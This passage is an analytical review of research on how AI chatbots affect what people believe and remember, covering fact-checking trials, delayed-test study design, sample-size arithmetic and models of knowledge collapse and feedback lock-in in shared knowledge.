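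Links to sources seem to work better than explanations alone. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues consider this experiment the cleanest evidence on the subject, and think links work because they make checking easier.

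People may not click on links, however. The chatbot in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues always gave links, but the linked pages made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. If links reduce overreliance without anyone opening them, they may work by reminding people that an answer needs support, or by making an answer with no links look suspicious. A link under an ungrounded answer could then wrongly reassure readers.

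### Teaching people where a model fails

Another approach is to teach people a model's weaknesses before they use it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested this on 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and repeated the task with the same questions.

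Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average gain was large. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. The lessons also made predictions worse on some subjects. For questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit.

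People who get better at predicting a model's failures don't necessarily produce better answers with it. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, using the same kind of lesson, found no improvement in the answers that people and the model produced together. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it alone. The lesson would help such a person only if they had another way to find the answer.

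Whether a weakness is worth teaching depends on two numbers:

coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern / all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three of the questions that fit the pattern wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by topic, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, covering 11.2%, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would have no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors. If this trend continues, teaching people where a model fails will help less as models improve, because the remaining errors will be scattered across topics that the model usually gets right.

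## Trials that follow people over weeks

A one-hour experiment can show how many wrong answers people accept, but not how many they still believe a month later. It also can't show whether regular users get worse at working without AI or gradually learn which answers to distrust. To answer these questions, researchers need a delayed unaided test, which measures what people believe or can do without AI's help some time after using it.

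Few trials include such a test, and the ones described here measured general skill or knowledge. None tested people on mistakes the AI had made in answering them.

### Four weeks of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) is a four-week study from the MIT Media Lab, presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. It tested whether talking to an AI fact-checker makes people better at spotting fake news by themselves. The researchers recruited 105 people in the United States and the UK, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

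In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person went through the same three steps:

1. They judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated.
2. They discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged the item again.
3. They judged four new items without help.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
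|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with before using it | +21.3 points |
| Unaided at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points |
| Unaided just after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |

The 6.8-point fall at the start of the session could be chance, but the 15.3-point fall after using the chatbot almost certainly isn't. Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the chatbot, at least for a short time after using it. That explanation requires the second fall to be larger than the first, but the 8.5-point difference has a standard error of roughly 6, so it could easily be chance too.

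Harder items could also explain the decline. The study spread 49 items across three sessions, or about 16 per session if split evenly, so a few unusually convincing fakes in week 4 would lower accuracy even if nobody's skill had changed. The analysis adjusts for differences between people but not between items. Accuracy fell on fake items but stayed about the same on real ones. If people had become more inclined to call everything real, their accuracy on real items would have risen. The pattern therefore fits either a loss of skill or harder fakes.

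Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as another possibility. The new items came at the end of a 40-minute session, after about nine exchanges with the chatbot on each earlier item. The same fatigue in every session couldn't cause a decline across sessions, but growing boredom could. In weeks 2 and 4, participants also had two extra items to judge at the end.

The study had no comparison group that judged the same items on the same dates without a chatbot, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show that AI caused the decline. Such a group would have faced the same difficulty and much of the same boredom. The evidence that people failed to improve is somewhat better. The 95% interval for the change at the start of the session runs from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise, so people probably learned little, unless the later items were harder and hid the improvement.

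The MIT Media Lab's public summary, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, goes further, stating that some people "got worse the more they used AI chatbots". But everyone attended the same number of sessions, so the study didn't compare heavy with light use. The summary also emphasises that people did better afterwards when the chatbot had asked guiding questions. That correlation was weak (0.29, p = 0.047), and Rani and colleagues had examined many conversational strategies. Guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy at the start of the session, before the chatbot had discussed the items, so the chatbot may have asked more of these questions when people were already doing well.

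*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) explains why this problem affects even randomised trials. Researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot, but each person then helps shape the conversation. The trial therefore measures the effect of being given the chatbot, not of any particular thing it said.

The study also can't show whether people learn when to distrust AI, because Rani and colleagues removed the six items their system had classified wrongly before the study began. Participants agreed with the chatbot more often as the weeks went by, which is sensible when a system is nearly always right.

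### A follow-up after one week

A larger experiment, published in September 2026, did have a control group. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, showed people in India, Singapore and the United States real photographs with misleading captions. One was a picture of a 2020 parade in Amish Ohio, with a caption claiming that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four conditions:

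- unrelated news and no fact-check (the control group)
- links to sources
- a written fact-check
- a chatbot that asked questions about the picture, the caption and the evidence before giving its verdict

Everyone then rated how true the claims were. The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by 0.097 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The improvements from links and written fact-checks were smaller and could be due to chance. All three kinds of fact-check made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

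About a week later, participants rated claims again without help. The chatbot group's score had fallen 0.100 points more than the control group's on a five-point scale (p = 0.090). Scores in the links and written fact-check groups had changed about as much as the control group's.

Jaidka and colleagues say the chatbot group's advantage reversed, and suggest that in India the chatbot may have made people worse at judging new claims. But the chatbot group started with an advantage of about 0.073 points, so a relative fall of 0.100 would leave it only 0.027 points behind the control group, which is practically nothing. The chatbot group would also have shown a relative fall on new claims if the chatbot had taught people only about the claims it discussed. The results are good evidence that the benefit faded, but weak evidence of harm.

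Some of the corrections may have lasted. Americans who had received any of the three kinds of fact-check improved by about half a point more than the control group on claims repeated in the follow-up, but they had no advantage on new claims. Jaidka and colleagues attribute this to the general benefit of seeing a claim twice. The control group had also seen the repeated claims twice, though, so participants may have remembered the corrections. However, the American result comes from a small minority of participants, and in Singapore the chatbot group did worse on repeated claims.

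The sample size is unclear. The paper gives it as about 2,200, but the groups it lists add up to 4,282 people, of whom 2,142 are in the follow-up analysis. The fieldwork ran from October 2024 to February 2025 and the chatbot used Llama 3.1, so the experiment tested a much older system than the paper's publication date suggests.

### Evidence that people learn

Other trials have found that AI leaves people better informed, at least in the short term. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research political topics such as immigration and climate change, some with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the others with a search engine. Before and after, everyone rated how far they agreed with true statements and with misinformation.

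Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and less of the misinformation. Researching a topic widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the study's scale, and chatbots widened it by 0.02 more than search did. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search users. In a second experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to flatter users or persuade them made no clear difference to what they believed.

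The claim that chatbots work "as effectively" as search is a little too strong. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. To show that the two methods are equivalent, the whole 95% interval for the difference would have to fit inside that range, but it runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could be worse than search by about a third of the total gain.

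The study had no delayed test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, which summarises the study, lists long-term effects among the questions for future research. The study also tested participants on statements chosen in advance, so someone could score better and still leave believing a wrong date that the test didn't cover.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey compared ChatGPT with Google and with no help in two nationally representative US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help and about as much as those who used Google.

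In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran a trial with California voters that included a delayed test. They asked 1,463 people questions about a measure on the November 2024 ballot. Half could consult the official voter guide, and half could consult a chatbot that drew its answers from the guide. On questions that required reading further into the guide, the chatbot raised the share of correct answers from 75.7% to about 89% and halved the share of wrong answers that people were highly confident about.

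About a week later, the two groups did equally well on a test without the guide or the chatbot. The chatbot had helped people find answers, but they remembered no more and no less than people who had used the guide, a careful official document. Participants could use their source between the two tests, but only about one in seven did.

### What students remember

Students have more reason to remember what they read, but the two trials with students had opposite results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half were allowed to use AI. All of them then took a test without help, and another a week later.

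The students who were allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher on the second, so about three-quarters of the gain lasted. Only 68% of them had used AI. If permission did not affect the rest, those who used AI gained nearly 10 points on the first test. Access to AI also led to more cheating on the first test, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

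*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) describes a trial that assigned 120 business students to study AI with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%. The reported statistics imply that only about 85 students took the test, so the result could be misleading if different kinds of students missed it in each group.

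The longer delay might explain the disagreement, but so might the way students used AI. Contractor and Reyes found lasting gains in test scores among students who asked AI to explain things. Among students who had it write for them, the improvement in their essays disappeared once they had to write without it. Unsupervised students may be more tempted to let AI do the work.

The longest follow-up of this kind is in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), where patients had access to a chatbot around the time of a medical visit through a link that expired immediately afterwards. Three to six months later, their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a diagnostic test than those of patients without access. The paper suggests that one exposure may have permanently changed what patients ask for, or that patients kept using other AI tools. A trial that ended after a week would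 have missed this later effect. The result doesn't show whether the additional tests were useful.

Rani and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Such conversations could presumably also give people lasting false beliefs, but testing this requires knowing what the AI got wrong.

### A trial aimed at subtle errors

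A trial could measure this as follows:

1. Give everyone the same everyday research tasks over several weeks. Randomly assign half to use a chatbot and half to use a search engine without AI summaries.
2. Log every answer the chatbot gives.
3. Have experts check the answers and list, for each person, the facts the chatbot got wrong and a sample of those it got right.
4. Some weeks after the last task, test each person on their own list without help. Give the same test to a partner from the search group who did the same tasks.

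The partner is necessary because people hold false beliefs for many reasons. If a chatbot user dates penicillin to 1929, they may have thought so all along, or found the wrong date on a website. The partner's answers show how often people would get the fact wrong without the chatbot.

These invented results show what the trial might find.

| Share of facts people know | Chatbot was wrong | Chatbot was right |
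|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 45% | 75% |
| Search partners | 60% | 65% |
| Difference | −15 points | +10 points |

A general knowledge quiz would hide the damage. If 4% of the chatbot's facts are wrong, a quiz on everything it told people would put its users ahead by

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 15 = 9 points

With no errors, they would have been ahead by 10 points, so the errors lowered their quiz score by one point. The trial would need a third group with an error-free chatbot to measure even that loss. If only half of the quiz covered facts that people had looked up, the loss would shrink to half a point. A test limited to the facts the chatbot got wrong would show the full 15-point loss.

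The comparison with partners is imperfect because, as Fresh and Shin's argument implies, people influence which errors they receive. Someone who knows little about a subject may ask vague questions, get more wrong answers and do badly on the test anyway. Scores on the facts that the chatbot got right provide a partial check, because such a person would probably do worse on those too.

Randomising which errors get corrected would solve this problem. Software would correct a random half of the errors that a checker found before the participant saw them. People who saw an error would then be comparable to people who got a correction instead. But the checking would have to be fast, so this version would miss errors that take an expert hours to find.

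The logs could also show whether people learn when to distrust the chatbot. If they do, they should accept fewer wrong answers in the last week than in the first, without rejecting more right ones. The trial should last long enough for habits to form. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that nonlinear patterns take at least four weeks to emerge.

Two delayed tests, perhaps at one week and six weeks, would show how fast false beliefs fade. Each should cover a different random half of the person's list, because answering a question once can make people remember it better.

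### How many people it needs

A common rule of thumb for comparing the averages of two equally large groups is

n = 16 × variance / effect²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores differ. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. It gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect.

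Suppose the trial also measures a general skill, such as spotting false claims without help, and researchers want to detect a 2-point drop. If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the variance is 144 and

n = 16 × 144 / 2² = 576 per group

Detecting a 1-point drop would take 2,304 people per group. A trial with 67 people per group, the number who completed the MIT study, could reliably detect only drops of about 6 points or more.

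The test on wrong facts needs far fewer people, even though scores on a few questions vary more. With a standard deviation of 30 points and a loss of 15 points, the formula gives 16 × 900 / 225 = 64 people per group. Those 64 must all have received at least one error, so the trial would have to recruit more.

Short tests make small effects hard to measure. On the five-question test in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 6.7 points equalled 0.27 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 25 points. With scores that variable, detecting a 2-point drop would take 2,500 people per group instead of 576.

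People who ignore their assignment further raise the number of participants a trial needs. If only 68% of the chatbot group use the chatbot, a 2-point drop among users becomes a 1.36-point drop for the whole group. If some of the search group also use AI, the difference between the groups shrinks further.

| Situation | People per group |
|---|---|
| Everyone follows their assignment and returns | 576 |
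| 20% drop out | 720 |
| 68% of the chatbot group use it, nobody drops out | 1,246 |
| 68% use it and 20% drop out | 1,558 |
| As above, and 20% of the search group also use AI | 3,125 |

Testing people at the start of a trial can reduce the number of participants needed. If people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves the variance, and therefore the number of participants. But the first test shouldn't include the facts that people will later look up, because that would alert them to what the researchers care about.

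### Dropout and changing models

Recruiting more people makes up for the lost numbers but not for the bias that dropout can cause. In the trial by Ash and colleagues, 20.1% of participants missed the second survey and 37.6% missed the third. If 20% of a chatbot group drop out, and they would have scored 10 points lower than those who stay, the group's measured average is 2 points too high, enough to hide the whole drop that the trial was designed to detect. The bias disappears if the same kinds of people leave the search group at the same rate, but people who catch a chatbot making mistakes may be especially likely to quit.

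Researchers should therefore invite everyone to the final test, including people who stopped using the chatbot, and analyse them in their original groups. They should also report dropout for each group and recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing scores.

Companies may update the chatbot during the trial. Ash and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o mini. A fixed version also reduces the work of checking answers, since similar questions will often produce the same errors. But the model may be out of date by the time the results appear. Researchers who want to study the product people actually use can let it change and record which version gave each answer. They would then have to start participants in batches, each with its own chatbot and search groups, so that both groups are always working in the same weeks.

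### Leaving errors uncorrected

The trial works only if researchers let people keep false beliefs for a while. Participants would see similar errors if they used a chatbot at home, so the trial may expose them to little extra risk. But once the checkers find an error, the researchers know that a particular person may believe something false, and they can't tell that person until after the last test.

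Leaving an error uncorrected until the delayed test seems acceptable for a wrong date in the history of medicine, but it isn't for a wrong drug dose. Checkers would need to work quickly and tell participants at once about any error that could affect their health, money or legal position. These errors would drop out of the delayed test, so the trial couldn't measure how long the most harmful false beliefs last. Researchers should at least report how many errors were removed this way.

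Participants also have to consent, and an honest consent form would mention that chatbots make mistakes. That warning could make participants more careful than ordinary users, but the effect should be small if the form uses the same general warning that chatbots already display. The logs also raise a privacy problem, because people ask chatbots about personal matters. Contractor and Reyes provided ChatGPT accounts for their experiment, so students didn't have to use their own.

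Jaidka and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem. Their control group saw false captions without any correction, and they report withholding the written debriefing until after the follow-up so that it wouldn't affect the results. But they also write that there was a debriefing at the end of each wave, which would have given the control group the corrections before the follow-up.

In a trial of subtle errors, each person should receive a list of the errors they saw, with the right answers and sources. Even this may not undo all the damage. Rani and colleagues review decades of research on the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on false information after a clear correction. A short test some weeks after this debriefing would show which errors people still believed, so the researchers could correct them again.

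## Models and records of long-run damage to shared knowledge

A trial lasting weeks can't follow an error that one person publishes and others copy for years. To study such errors, researchers build mathematical models of shared knowledge, the facts and sources that a community draws on. They also examine public records such as Wikipedia.

A very simple model shows that the rate of correction matters as much as the rate of error. Imagine an encyclopedia with a fixed number of entries, each either true or false. Every year a share e of the true entries becomes false, because someone introduces a mistake or the facts change, and readers correct a share c of the false ones. The false share, f, stops changing when new errors and corrections balance:

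e(1 − f) = cf, so f = e/(e + c)

If e is 1% and c is 10%, the false share settles at 9%. If errors become harder to notice and c falls to 2%, the false share rises to 33%, even though people make mistakes no more often. Even if AI also halved the rate of new errors, the false share would still settle at 20%.

The damage would appear slowly. In the first year after c falls to 2%, the false share rises only from 9.1% to 9.8%, and after five years it reaches only 12.5%. A study covering the first year or two could easily miss it.

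The model assumes that both rates stay constant, that every entry is equally likely to go wrong, that corrections are always right and that one false entry never causes another. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because people and AI systems copy from encyclopedias. Suppose errors spread, so that each year an additional 5% × f of the true entries becomes false.

| False share in the long run | Readers correct 10% of errors a year | Readers correct 2% a year |
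|---|---|---|
| Errors don't spread | 9% | 33% |
| Errors spread | 15% | 69% |

The rates are invented, but they show that hard-to-notice errors do much more damage if they also spread.

Worries of this kind are much older than AI. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) cites the twelfth-century Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te, who argued that the rise of books led people to stop memorising and comparing texts, and so to repeat errors. In the model, that would be a fall in c.

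### Damage from accurate advice

Careless speech does harm because it contains inaccuracies. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a way for AI to damage shared knowledge by giving people accurate advice. Their argument has five steps:

1. Good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms, and is useless to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret it.
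2. The same effort produces both. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs one system and also learns something that could help others. The repair is the programmer's reward, and the benefit to others doesn't affect how hard the programmer works.
3. General knowledge goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear, so a community has to keep renewing it.
4. AI supplies context-specific advice. The better the advice, the less people gain from working things out themselves, so they make less effort.
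5. Less effort means less general knowledge, which makes effort less worthwhile, so people cut back further.

The model measures general knowledge by its precision X, which is higher when the community's best estimate of the facts is closer to the truth. If E is the community's total effort, g is how much each unit of effort adds and s is how fast the world changes, next period's precision X′ is given by

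1/X′ = 1/(X + gE) + s

Whether general knowledge can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. A 10% lower reward reduces effort by 10% if the elasticity is 1, and by about 34% if it is 4.

The critical value of the elasticity is 4. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. People's actual effort also falls, because general knowledge makes effort worthwhile. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls to half, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

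If the elasticity is above 4, there is a tipping point in general knowledge. A community that starts above it keeps a high level of general knowledge, while one that starts below it ends up with none. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point. Beyond a certain accuracy, no community can sustain any general knowledge, however much it starts with. The long-run level is still well above zero just before this threshold, then drops suddenly to zero beyond it.

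When the elasticity is below 4, there is no tipping point, but general knowledge still declines as AI gets more accurate, and it approaches zero if accuracy increases without limit.

People are better off with moderately accurate AI than with none, but beyond some level further accuracy makes them worse off. In very large communities, the best level approaches a fixed fraction of the level that causes total collapse:

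best accuracy / collapse threshold = elasticity / (1 + elasticity)

Since total collapse requires an elasticity above 4, this fraction is always over 80%. A regulator who aimed for the best level would therefore have little room for error. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the regulator could add noise to AI advice, first suppressing the advice completely until general knowledge recovers and then capping its accuracy. Better ways of sharing what people learn would also help, and in the model they have no downside.

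The formula for undetected harm would give zero here because it multiplies by the error rate. Audits and detection experiments would also find nothing wrong. More accurate answers would reduce careless speech but make this problem worse.

Subtle errors wouldn't protect general knowledge the way deliberate noise could. In the model, noise restores effort because people know the advice has become less reliable. If people don't notice the errors, they will make as little effort as if the advice were right, so the community will get wrong answers and lose general knowledge too.

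### Objections to the model

Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical", and critics have mostly attacked its assumptions. In the model, each generation lives for one period, and its members are identical and work only for their own benefit. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include older experts who teach, check and preserve knowledge for the sake of others. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in every human population studied have kept working for their families after their childbearing years. AI advice takes away the private reward for learning, but these experts don't work for that reward, so Robbins argues that even a few of them would prevent general knowledge from falling to zero.

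Acemoglu and colleagues get the same result when they let AI generate some general knowledge without human effort. If s is 1, the maximum precision is 1, and a constant contribution of 0.01 per period would keep precision at about 0.1 even if nobody else made any effort.

However, general knowledge still falls in this version as AI advice improves, and a tenth of the maximum is not much. AI could eventually reduce the supply of experts too, because people who learn less early in their careers will have less to teach later. Robbins proposes paying senior practitioners to audit AI output and turn the failures they find into better standards and training data. This would raise c in the encyclopedia model, so it could be worth doing even if Acemoglu and colleagues are wrong.

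In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) raise probably the most important objection, that the elasticity of effort is unknown. They expect it to vary between fields. Licensing and liability force doctors and lawyers to keep learning, whereas someone fixing a spreadsheet may choose to stop. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that professional standards make effort less elastic.

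Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the response by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times. Researchers would track how much people contribute to shared repositories and how many stop contributing. This would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the elasticity is above 4, because that threshold refers to the response of effort to its reward, and Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy.

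They also object that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge, although AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, has done so. The basic model does assume this, but Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption in two extensions. In one, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. In the other, it helps people pool what they know, and the pessimistic conclusion holds unless this help grows too quickly as AI advice gets more accurate. AI probably adds the most general knowledge in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the results, and the least where checking is slow or expensive.

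Kallel and El Louadi suggest testing the model by watching whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing, which they call the model's most distinctive prediction. But the original model treats the accuracy of AI advice as fixed. The advice becomes useless because people can no longer interpret it, so advice that stayed accurate would not refute the model.

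Plato's *Phaedrus* contains a warning that writing would weaken memory, and later technologies prompted similar fears, which Kallel and El Louadi consider mostly unfounded. They admit that AI may be different because it can replace reasoning, not just store the results. They also doubt that any company would make its product less accurate on purpose. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks the model understates the danger, because markets reward companies for selling predictions but do little to reward people for checking and sharing knowledge.

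### Narrowing

AI could also reduce what a community knows by repeating the most common ideas. Peterson calls this knowledge collapse, a term that Acemoglu and colleagues use for something different. In Peterson's model, every AI answer is true, but rare knowledge is missing.

The model represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can each pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. The public's picture of the world comes from the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample brings that picture closer to the truth, so they have a reason to seek out neglected ideas.

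Peterson measures the gap between what the public believes and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The results after nine generations were as follows.

| Price of an AI sample | Gap between public picture and truth |
|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

Peterson describes the last gap as 3.2 times the first, but the figures imply more than four times.

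These results depend heavily on how much the AI leaves out. By default, it omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which on an ordinary bell curve is about 45% of knowledge. When it omits only knowledge beyond two standard deviations, or about 5%, the effect is minimal. The damage is also smaller when people quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable.

The loss keeps getting worse only if new generations take the public's picture as the full range of what there is to know. Without this turnover, the tails get thinner and then the picture stays stable. Peterson also suggests that AI systems summarising other AI systems' summaries could have the same effect as generational turnover, but much faster.

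Researchers have tested one part of this account, the claim that AI output is narrow. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models for information on 155 topics, split 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of different claims:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. A model that makes one of them 85% of the time and the other three 5% each scores only 1.8.

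The diversity of models' answers rose substantially between late 2022 and 2025, which is evidence against a steady narrowing. But every model's answers were less diverse than the top 40 Google results on the same topics. Letting models search the web increased diversity, though the gain varied by country. On topics specific to one country, the models' built-in knowledge matched English Wikipedia more closely than Wikipedia in the local language.

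This measure counts claims whether or not they are true, so a model could score higher by making more mistakes. This might partly explain why smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) avoid the problem by counting only valid answers. They found that leading models often give the same few standard answers to questions that have many. Neither study shows that people's knowledge has become narrower, because both examined models rather than readers.

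### Feedback and lock-in

AI systems also learn from people whom earlier AI systems have influenced. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could entrench a false belief. In their model, users repeatedly measure a quantity, each time with some random error. An AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to them. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

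Let a be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and b the weight each user gives to the AI's. The belief locks in when

n × a × b > 1

With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Above it, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so later evidence has little effect.

With millions of users, the condition looks easy to meet only if a stays constant as n grows. As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group. If the AI gives each user a weight of 1/n, the condition becomes b > 1, meaning users must trust the AI more than themselves.

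A locked-in belief may also be almost right. The theorem proves that it will never settle on exactly the true value, but it doesn't give the size of the error. If 10,000 users make independent errors, the average of their first estimates will typically be off by about a hundredth of one user's error, and the belief will stay roughly there. Lock-in is much more dangerous when users share the same misconception, because averaging won't remove it.

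Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small 2025 model. Each had an opinion on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people, and regularly consulted an AI authority that drew its views from the group. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. However, the simulated people received no new evidence, and the same model simulated everyone, so the convergence may come partly from the model's tendencies. The topics were also mostly matters of opinion, which limits what the simulation can show about false beliefs.

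Their test on real data used WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year covered, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They then checked whether the trend bent downwards when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On their main measure, it did at all three updates they could examine, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

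Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems fair. An update can change who uses a model and what they use it for, as well as what the model has learned from earlier users. People also don't express everything they believe in their messages, and less variety doesn't mean more error, since a group also becomes less varied when it abandons a false belief.

A related model suggests that feedback does less harm when it is slow. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who start with independent pieces of information, then learn from one another and from an AI trained on their beliefs. The ideal outcome is a simple average of everyone's original information. If the AI updates slowly enough, some choices of training data bring people closer to that average than they would get without the AI, across a wide range of communities. If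 it updates too quickly, it repeats beliefs it has just influenced, and no choice of training data reliably helps. Several AI systems that each specialise in one topic or community do better than a single global one, because an error in one doesn't automatically spread to the others. The paper doesn't test the model on data.

Feedback can also pass through human writers. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates models that retrieve their own earlier text, gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them. A detector of AI text wouldn't flag the article, but another model might later cite it as independent support for the same list. Writers who rely on Google's top results create a similar loop, though AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

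### Fewer questions and fewer edits

Researchers can use public question-and-answer sites to check whether people share less knowledge when AI is available. The main example has been Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to comparable platforms and regions with restricted access to ChatGPT.

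The comparison between sites is important because a site can decline for other reasons. Suppose questions on one site fall from 100 a day to 60, while questions on a similar site with few ChatGPT users fall from 100 to 80. In a before-and-after comparison of the first site alone, ChatGPT would appear to have caused a 40% drop. If the first site would otherwise have declined as much as the second, it would have had 80 questions a day, so the drop due to ChatGPT is from 80 to 60, or 25%.

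The method fails if something else affected only one of the sites, such as a change in its rules, or if one was already declining faster than the other. It underestimates ChatGPT's effect if people on the comparison site also used ChatGPT. Still, a general slump in programming would have affected both sites, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT reduced public questions on Stack Overflow.

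The drop in posts is much weaker evidence that shared knowledge shrank. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see them. Many of the missing questions may also have been easy ones that the site had already answered. Researchers would need to know how many new problems and solutions disappeared, not just how many posts.

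The evidence on Wikipedia is similar. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that shares two authors with the knowledge-collapse paper. The study found that people read and wrote articles less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Comparing subjects within Wikipedia rules out causes that affect the whole site equally. But ChatGPT may be best at subjects that already had thorough articles, which need fewer edits anyway. The knowledge-collapse paper says the evidence "strongly indicates" that AI caused the decline on Stack Overflow. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the same paper for the public, more cautiously calls the evidence from both sites "suggestive".

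Neither study measured how many errors the sites contain, and having fewer contributors could reduce new mistakes as well as corrections. Wikipedia's edit history would allow a more direct test, because it preserves old versions of each article. Experts could check a sample of articles, trace each error to the edit that introduced it, and see how long it survived. The sample would have to include uncorrected errors, since leaving them out would make errors seem to disappear faster than they do. For comparison, the average error in the encyclopedia model lasts 1/c years, which is 10 years if readers correct 10% of errors a year and 50 years if they correct 2%.

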